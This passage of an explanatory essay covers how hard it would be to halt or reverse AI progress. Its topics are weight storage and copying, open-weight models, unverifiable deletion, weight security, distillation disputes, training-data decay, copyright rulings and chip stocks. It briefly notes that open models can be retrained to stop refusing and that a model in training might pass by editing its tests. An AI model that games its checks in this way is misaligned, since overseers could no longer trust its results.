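| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | File size | Copying time | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, larger model | 32 billion | 2 | 64 GB | 9 minutes | $2 |
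| A model of 1 trillion weights | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | $30 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 2.8 trillion | about 0.56 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | $47 |
| Kimi K3 at two bytes | 2.8 trillion | 2 | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | $168 |

Even if drives cost ten times the assumed price, storing a copy of Kimi K3 would cost less than $500. The Olmo training run cost $2.75 million, more than a million times the price of the disk space for the resulting weights. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a small cluster of a few chips can run it.

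### The models anyone can already download

Developers in three countries published or updated very large open-weight models in 2026:

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Total weights | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | 52 billion |
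| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion |

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, as the company's flagship. Chinese models lead among open models. Mistral claims first place only among Western open models on one widely used index, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026) reports that Meta makes a similar claim for American open models. Mint adds that two high-end Apple desktop computers can together run Meta's model.

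The licences vary. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists GLM-5 under the MIT licence, and Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, change and sell the software with few conditions. The largest models have stricter terms. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products that use the model must display its name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers its model as a service.

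These conditions protect the developers' income, and large companies with lawyers will probably respect them, but they have little effect on someone who secretly runs a private copy.

Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models exist. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) cites an analysis that found Alibaba's Qwen to be the most downloaded model family. Meta announced in March 2025 that downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion. Download counts exaggerate the number of holders, because automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times. They also leave out copies people pass directly to each other.

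The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. It found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The four-month figure dates from May, before Kimi K3 came out.

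The lag of open-weight models varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag can look smaller in developers' own tests. Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a test of work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on a scientific version of that test, the open model scored 38.1% and Astra 68.1%. Both sets of scores appear in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. According to the same report, the model placed first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in a ranking based on real users' sessions.

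Open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, so a restraint could take back only about that much progress. If every company deleted its closed models tomorrow, the public would still have models about as good as the best of the previous spring or summer.

### How weights decay

A stored model can become useless if the disk holding it fails, if nobody has the chips or software to run it, or if its knowledge is out of date. Extra copies protect only against disk failure.

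Suppose that an abandoned copy of a model's weights has a 90% chance of being unreadable after twenty years, and that copies fail independently. The chance of losing every copy would be about 35% with ten copies and roughly 1 in 38,000 with a hundred. The weights would be much more likely to survive if owners checked their disks and recopied the files. Small models are safest because far more people have room to store them.

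Closed models have less of this protection. There may be dozens or hundreds of copies, but one company owns them all, so a bankruptcy or a single decision could remove every one. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That protects the weights against carelessness while the company lasts, but not against what happens to them afterwards.

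Missing software affects every copy of a model equally. For example, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use a method that Moonshot developed for relating words to one another. A program written for ordinary transformers can't run the model, so anyone who archives the weights should also save a program that can. If that program were lost, a programmer or a coding agent could write another from the published description, but a description can't replace missing chips.

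Every copy also goes out of date, though this matters less than it might seem. A model trained in 2026 would have no information about the following twenty years, and its advice on software or tax law would gradually become useless. Its mathematics and chemistry would date much more slowly. Users could also supply recent documents, since Kimi K3 can process about a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long books.

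Most models fall out of use long before this because a rival releases something better. A successful restraint would slow this replacement. If nobody trained a more capable model, the best weights of 2026 would still be the best in 2046, and people would have more reason to look after them.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Governments have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Sworn statements can work inside one country, where lying in one is a crime and former employees can report the lie. A rival government would have no such power over the people making the statement.

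Barnett argues that a developer could not prove to another state that it had deleted a model, even if it had. Part of the difficulty is that training can create many copies of the weights. The chips usually work in groups, and either each group holds a full set of weights or the groups share one. The program also saves checkpoints, which are copies from partway through the run, so that staff can go back after a fault, as NVIDIA's staff did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. A team that saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have about 650 by the end of a run as long as Olmo's main stage. The early ones would be poor models, but the last few would be nearly as good as the finished one.

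An inspector could ask for secure records of every copy. Barnett argues that someone might still have taken the weights from the machines without leaving a record, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it owns the machines. He calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

Copies of model weights are harder to account for than nuclear bombs, because copying a file uses up no material that an inspector could later find missing. After South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, inspectors could compare the records of how much enriched uranium its plants had produced with the amount that remained. A missing bomb would have shown up as a shortfall.

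For a model that could cause a catastrophe, Barnett proposes monitoring the developer's chip use and watching for any attempt to move the weights elsewhere. He concedes that this may fail if somebody copied the weights before monitoring began. He therefore wants governments to prevent such models from being trained, and he rates both developing and releasing one as "almost impossible" to reverse. He includes models that could do great harm themselves, models that could help to build such a system, and models that someone could modify to do either.

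The argument is convincing about whether rivals can prove deletion to each other, but deletion can still be useful. It leaves fewer copies for a thief to find, and an honest developer would no longer have the file. The larger weakness of deletion is that a developer that still had its chips, data and staff could soon train a similar model.

### Keeping weights secret

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known scale for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should be able to stop:

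| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a limited effort |
| 3 | Organised criminals and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some developers have adopted similar scales. Google DeepMind used RAND's own levels in its 2025 safety framework, recommending up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard intended to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not claim that the standard would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

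Higher security levels require spending on guards and equipment, and they also restrict how a company uses its weights. Weights are easier to protect when nobody uses them, but a company earns money by running its model on many machines in several places, and its researchers need access to improve it. Each restriction slows this work, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't.

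The best-known leaks came from people who had permission to use the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on a public message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them, and within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee at one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

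Other incidents involved secrets about AI but apparently no weights. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit Chinese firms.

These cases do not show how often states try to steal weights or how often they succeed, because thieves have good reason to keep quiet and the owner still has the original weights and may never notice the theft.

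### Distillation

Competitors can gain part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation. They collect questions, record the model's answers, discard the poor ones and train their own model to produce similar text. Researchers at Stanford University had nearly finished an early example, Alpaca, two weeks after Meta announced its LLaMA models. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than $100. Alpaca followed instructions much better than LLaMA did, although it made more mistakes than the researchers' first tests suggested.

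DeepSeek provided a clearer measurement when it distilled its own R1 model. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead used large-scale reinforcement learning on the same starting model. Distillation worked better and took less computing power here, but it needed a strong teacher model and a capable student model.

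Weights are harder to withhold than their security level suggests, because every customer of a closed model receives outputs that could help to train a competitor. OpenAI withheld some of the most useful outputs when it hid o1's full reasoning, but a company still has to show customers the answers they pay for.

Distillation became a subject of dispute between governments in 2026. In February OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that companies routinely and legitimately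 distill their own models, but it objected to competitors breaking its terms of service and warned that the copied models were unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China has rejected the accusation and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses it to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

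Some critics see a double standard, because people have accused the same American companies of training on books and web pages without permission. Copying also goes in both directions. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for one of its own models. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not have to get around a ban on access.

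Public evidence makes it plausible that large-scale distillation took place, but it does not show how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures this contribution. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.6% of the text in Olmo's main training stage. That is far too little to replace the main stage but many times what DeepSeek needed to teach the smaller model to reason. DeepSeek also wrote in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper that some web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the last part of its base model's main training.

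The effect of withholding closed models depends on how much distillation contributes to open models' progress. If the American agencies are right, open models would fall further behind once closed developers stopped selling access to their best systems. The lag would change much less if Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own research.

### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, as American officials debated what to do about Chinese models, a group of technology companies published a letter asking Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on open weights. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that the number of supporters rose from 25 to 50 within a day. OpenAI and Google were among the new supporters, while Amazon and Anthropic had not signed. Nvidia, whose chief executive backed the campaign,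 has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run these models.

The first practical argument for open release is that it gives users control over the model. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. It can also keep using a version that works, whereas the provider of a closed model may withdraw it at 60 days' notice, according to AI Central. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model, but outsiders usually can't check the training data, which limits this scrutiny.

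Supporters also argue that open weights stop a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology and at what price. Willison found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through one online marketplace on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so competition had not yet lowered the price, but users no longer depended on Moonshot to keep the model available. Open weights are still a limited check on power because, although anyone may download them, only organisations with expensive servers can run the largest models at full speed, and only a few companies can afford to train their successors.

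The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict or shut down the service, but if the model is open, the company can only ask people to stop using it. Barnett adds that the largest models are still small enough to run on clusters that inspectors are unlikely to monitor.

Developers try to reduce the danger before they publish. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though it admits that the model could make real attacks easier. Refusals are a weak safeguard in an open model, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Moonshot went further and removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is harder to reverse. But in Moonshot's own tests, the published version still solved 81% of the problems in a difficult security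 benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new release with. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By that standard, a model slightly weaker than several already available adds little risk, but the first open model with a seriously dangerous new ability could add a great deal. Its developer might not recognise the ability until after the release.

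Waiting would give developers more time to find such abilities. A company could sell access to a model for some months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Recent gaps between offering access and publishing weights have been short, at 11 days for Kimi K3, about 12 for K3.1 Pro and 23 for Mistral Large 4. In each case the developer had already announced when it would release the weights, so withholding them would have meant breaking a public promise.

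## Data: text, records and training tasks

Losing the training data would not disable any existing model, but it would limit what people could train next. Developers use four kinds of data:

- web text, which supplies most of a model's general knowledge
- books and licensed collections, such as newspaper archives
- human demonstrations and ratings, which include example answers by paid writers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and records of how customers use a product
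- practice tasks with automatic scoring, which developers use for reinforcement learning

Anyone with access to these files can copy them, and a drive full of them is easy to hide. The four kinds of data differ more in how they decay, who can keep them private and how long they would take to replace. The times below are rough estimates.

| Kind | What decays | Who can withhold it | Time to replace a lost collection |
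|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | The original pages, often within years | Site owners, for new pages only | Days if a copy exists, never if nobody saved one |
| Books and licensed collections | Very little | Copyright owners, in part | Months to buy and scan |
| Human demonstrations and ratings | User records that companies delete | The company that collected them | Months for paid work, years for records from a popular product |
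| Practice tasks | Their usefulness, as models learn to solve them | The company that made or bought them | Probably months |

### What the public collections could replace

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has saved hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and publishes a new batch about once a month. It gathers them with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Anyone can download them, but the raw data is full of menus, advertisements and duplicates.

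Researchers at Hugging Face cleaned 96 of these batches to make FineWeb, which Guilherme Penedo and colleagues described in 2024. They extracted the main text, kept the English pages, and removed low-quality pages and near-duplicates, which left 15 trillion tokens. The Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, is a smaller collection for developers who want to avoid copyright disputes. It holds eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text. That is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, assuming four bytes per token, which is roughly the ratio in the Olmo collection.

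Some Chinese developers disclose how much text they train on. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion. FineWeb alone has about as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using fresh text. Four passes over FineWeb would then be roughly equivalent to training on nearly 60 trillion tokens. Their largest model had about 9 billion weights, so the finding may not hold exactly for much larger ones.

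FineWeb is a less complete substitute for Qwen3's training data than its token count suggests, because Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and includes a lot of code and mathematics. Public collections of multilingual text, code and mathematics also exist, so a developer could probably replace most of the text for the main training stage. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, would support much less. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train models of 7 billion weights that performed about as well as Meta's 2023 LLaMA models of the same size. Developers training far larger frontier models would run short of openly licensed text.

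### Dead pages and closed sites

Web pages disappear quickly. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found that 38% of pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Of the pages from 2023, 8% were gone by that October. In most cases the website still worked but someone had removed the page. A steady loss of about 5% a year would produce the ten-year figure, but 8% of the 2023 pages disappeared in under a year, so pages seem to disappear fastest when they are new.

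The researchers drew their sample from Common Crawl's archives, so Common Crawl had already saved every page they counted as lost. Pages that no crawler visited are missing from the study, and many of those are probably gone for good. Other archives have large gaps. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* estimates that the Wayback Machine, its public collection of old web pages, has saved only about 15% of the dead pages.

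Site owners can also keep a page online but ask AI companies not to collect it, using robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data comes from, checked these files for some 14,000 websites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for three public collections of web text. The share of text from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and news sites added restrictions fastest.

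One of the three collections, C4, consists entirely of pages that Common Crawl gathered in April 2019. The bans of 2023 and 2024 removed nothing from it, and people had already downloaded it many times. Even direct requests to delete old copies have had little effect. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives still contained articles that publishers had asked it to remove.

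Later studies count websites instead of text, so their figures are not comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked OpenAI's main crawler in August and September 2025. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about three quarters of the news publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

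Site owners have a financial reason to do this. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles over 16% of internet traffic. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages per visitor, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

A crawler can ignore robots.txt, which has no legal force of its own. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was using disguised crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Cloudflare had begun blocking AI crawlers by default that July. Blocking is stronger than robots.txt because Cloudflare's servers can refuse to deliver the page.

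These bans restrict the collection of new text but don't affect text already collected. The new text still available to developers who obey the bans might also be less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their block lists up to May 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not. The bans can also leave gaps in future archives. In 2025, 9.5% of the top million sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, and a page that disappears before any archive saves it can't be recovered.

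### What courts have ordered

Copyright owners can ask a court to make a company pay or destroy files. Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission.

The case against Anthropic has gone furthest. The company had stored more than 7 million pirated books, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. It had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was scanning books the company had bought, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). He did not accept downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and keeping them in a general collection.

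Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them. Courthouse News reports that it must do so within 30 days of the final judgment. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* notes an exception for files that the law requires the company to preserve. That exception may matter because some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing.

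The settlement does not affect Anthropic's models. The company stated that it had used no part of the two pirate collections to train a commercially released language model. One objector asked for AI models to be deleted and another for an end to training on scanned books, but the judge ruled that both requests went beyond the settlement. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, stresses that Anthropic gets no licence for future training. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could buy and scan the same books. At $20 a copy, all 482,460 would cost less than $10 million before scanning. Anthropic could therefore legally replace the files it must destroy fairly cheaply.

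In the same week as Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors who sued had given too little evidence that Meta's models harmed their sales, but he added that training without permission would often be unlawful. The National Law Review reports that those authors are now pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded their books through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others.

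In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, deciding against ROSS. The company had built a legal search tool using material based on about 25,000 case summaries from a rival, Westlaw. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court rejected fair use partly because the copying hurt a growing market for licensing such summaries as training data. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which did not generate text, from systems that do.

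A larger case against OpenAI and Microsoft combines claims from *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that both sides asked the judge to decide on fair use without a trial, and that in November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the fair use question as unsettled at the start of November.

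European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If higher courts adopted the Munich view, copyright owners might be able to seek court orders against the weights as well as the data.

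Legal pressure has not removed the pirate libraries. American authorities seized the web addresses of one of the largest, Z-Library, in November 2022, and Argentine police arrested two alleged operators. Months earlier, an anonymous group had copied millions of Z-Library's books to create Pirate Library Mirror. The same group then launched Anna's Archive, which offers whole collections for download through BitTorrent. In 2024 a New York court ordered the operators of Library Genesis to pay textbook publishers $30 million, but the publishers did not know who the operators were. Courts can make using these files expensive for a large company, but they have much less power over an anonymous group or a state that ignores their rulings.

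### Training data written by models

Developers can also use models to generate new training data. They can have a model rewrite a web page as a textbook passage, or they can have it attempt a problem many times, then keep only the answers that a program marks as correct. Distillation often uses such data. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model released in 2024. This data made up 40% of the main training mix.

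Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training language models on text written by earlier models can make them worse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained its successor on text that the first model wrote, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer content and passed its mistakes on to the next. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

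Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this collapse depends on throwing away the original text. They compared the two approaches mathematically for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. If E is the error of the first generation, the error after n generations is:

Replacing the old data each time: n × E

Adding to the old data: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

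After ten generations, the first error is 10E, while the second is at most about 1.55E and can never exceed 1.65E. The paper's experiments with small language models showed a similar pattern. Old collections of human writing could become more valuable as synthetic text spreads, because they keep later models from drifting.

Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of worked solutions much better than for a shortage of new facts. Programs can check sums and code but can't reliably check an account of a historical event, so a model's factual errors are harder to filter out. A model also can't supply news that wasn't in its training data or input.

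### User records and practice tasks

The data that companies collect or commission for themselves is probably the least copied, though outsiders cannot count the copies. Web crawlers cannot reach this data, and customers never receive it.

Records of real use show what people ask for and when they reject an answer. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. WildChat, one of the larger public collections, contains a million conversations with about 2.5 million prompts, equal to less than two minutes of ChatGPT's traffic at that rate. A newcomer could hire people to write example answers but would need a popular product to gather records on this scale.

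User records are also among the few kinds of data that companies delete routinely, because of privacy rules and their own promises. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025 a court in the copyright case ordered the company to keep such chats as evidence, and that duty lasted until September.

Practice tasks take more work to make than their size suggests. A programming task might start from an open-source project in which someone fixed a bug. The AI developer restores the bug, packages the project with the software it needs, asks the model for a repair, and runs the project's tests to check it. The developer must also make sure that the model can't pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Developers call the whole package an environment.

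Some training environments are public. In 2025 John Yang and colleagues released SWE-smith, a collection of about 50,000 programming tasks built from 128 open-source projects, with many of the bugs planted automatically. But DeepSeek published R1's method and weights without the questions it had used for reinforcement learning. In September 2025 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which suggests that the public tasks are not good enough. Specialist firms make many of these tasks and may sell them to several developers, so even private ones can spread.

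A stored task also loses value as models improve. In DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing from a question it always answers correctly, so tasks that are hard for today's models may be useless for training their successors. A halt in training would slow this loss, but the software inside each environment would still age.

Scher suggests that non-proliferation rules, which aim to stop dangerous technology from spreading, could cover high-quality environments as well as secret algorithms. Companies would then have to secure what they already have. He expects this to delay a forbidden project at first but not to give lasting assurance that it hasn't advanced. That seems right, since a capable group could build its own tasks from public code with help from an open-weight model.

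He also proposes that inspectors review the data used in training. They might limit how much of it was written by a model, or allow no more than 5% of it to be computer code, so that the resulting model would be worse at AI research. Both rules depend on proving which data went into a model, and Scher says the methods for this are not ready to use. Defining which improvements to data are forbidden would also be difficult. Even a reliable review would cover only training on chips that inspectors already monitor, so a secret data centre could still train on whatever data its owners had saved.

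## Chips already built: how long they last and who can find them

The owners of a secret data centre could copy data and weights from anyone who had them, but they would have to obtain physical chips. A ban on new AI chips would still leave tens of millions in use. How much those chips would weaken the ban depends on how long they last and whether inspectors can find them.

### How many there are and who has them

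AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that this measure relies on published specifications and that real performance can differ.

By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. That total follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's share at around 5 million, or roughly a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the total had tripled in a year. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

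Two rough calculations extend the estimate to the end of 2026. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times the previous year's 13 million, the total would be about 53 million. The other starts from the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents if they all had as much computing power per megawatt as the five largest. Epoch AI believes these sites contain 46% of the installed total, which would then be about 37 million, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. This second figure also leaves out chips not yet installed. For working out what might happen to the stock, 40 million is a reasonable round figure.

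The largest sites are all in the United States. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes, shows how far behind one large Chinese site is:

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
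| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rented abroad. Other owners held the remaining share, roughly a quarter, and Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it has no full breakdown of them.

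The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the total. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, rented nearly all of theirs, so a government could cut off much of their supply through a few cloud companies.

### Three different lifetimes

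AI chips have a physical, an accounting and an economic lifetime, as a delivery van does. The van may run for 20 years, but its owner spreads the cost over five years in the accounts and replaces it after eight because newer vans use less fuel.

The best-known figures on physical failure come from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, whose largest model it trained on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of these stops to faulty chips and 72 to the memory attached to them. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

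(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

This is a rate of faults, and Meta did not report how many chips it had to throw away. Some of the faulty chips may have worked again after a restart or repair. The run also covered less than two months of the chips' lives.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Shengkun Cui and colleagues, 2025) later examined the faults in more detail, using two and a half years of records from Delta, an American research computer with 1,056 Nvidia chips. Each H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, the previous model, but the H100's other critical parts were more reliable. The researchers estimated that a larger system would need about 5% extra chips to cover for those out of service. The error records also don't show how many chips were permanently lost.

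The accounting lifetime is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost. A company that spends $30 billion on chips records a cost of $5 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years, and $10 billion if it assumes three. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. He thought two or three years was realistic and estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without making money.

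The companies disagreed too. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. Evidence from 2026 supports the longer estimates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, when the chip was more than three years old. But a shortage can raise the price of old equipment, so this does not prove that H100s will still be profitable after six years if chips become easier to get.

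A chip reaches the end of its economic life when its owner would do better to replace it. The cost of electricity alone is rarely reason enough. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, compared with the Olmo team's price of $2 for an hour on the same chip. A shortage of power is a stronger reason to replace old chips. Judging by figures from Sastry and colleagues, a megawatt supports at most about 800 H100s. At Colossus 2, a megawatt supports newer chips with the computing power of nearly 1,200 H100s. An owner who cannot get more electricity may therefore scrap chips that still work.

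A ban on new chips would remove that reason, because the owner would have nothing newer to install. Any chip that earned more than its running costs would then be worth keeping, and people might bring retired ones back into service. A chip that is unprofitable in a growing market could still train a forbidden model after a ban, since it does as many calculations per second as when it was new.

### A stock that nobody replaces

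Suppose that all production of AI chips stopped and that a fixed share f of the remaining chips failed for good every year. The share left after t years would be:

Share left = (1 − f)^t

The Llama 3 faults suggest trying 9%, but the true rate of permanent failure could be much lower or higher:

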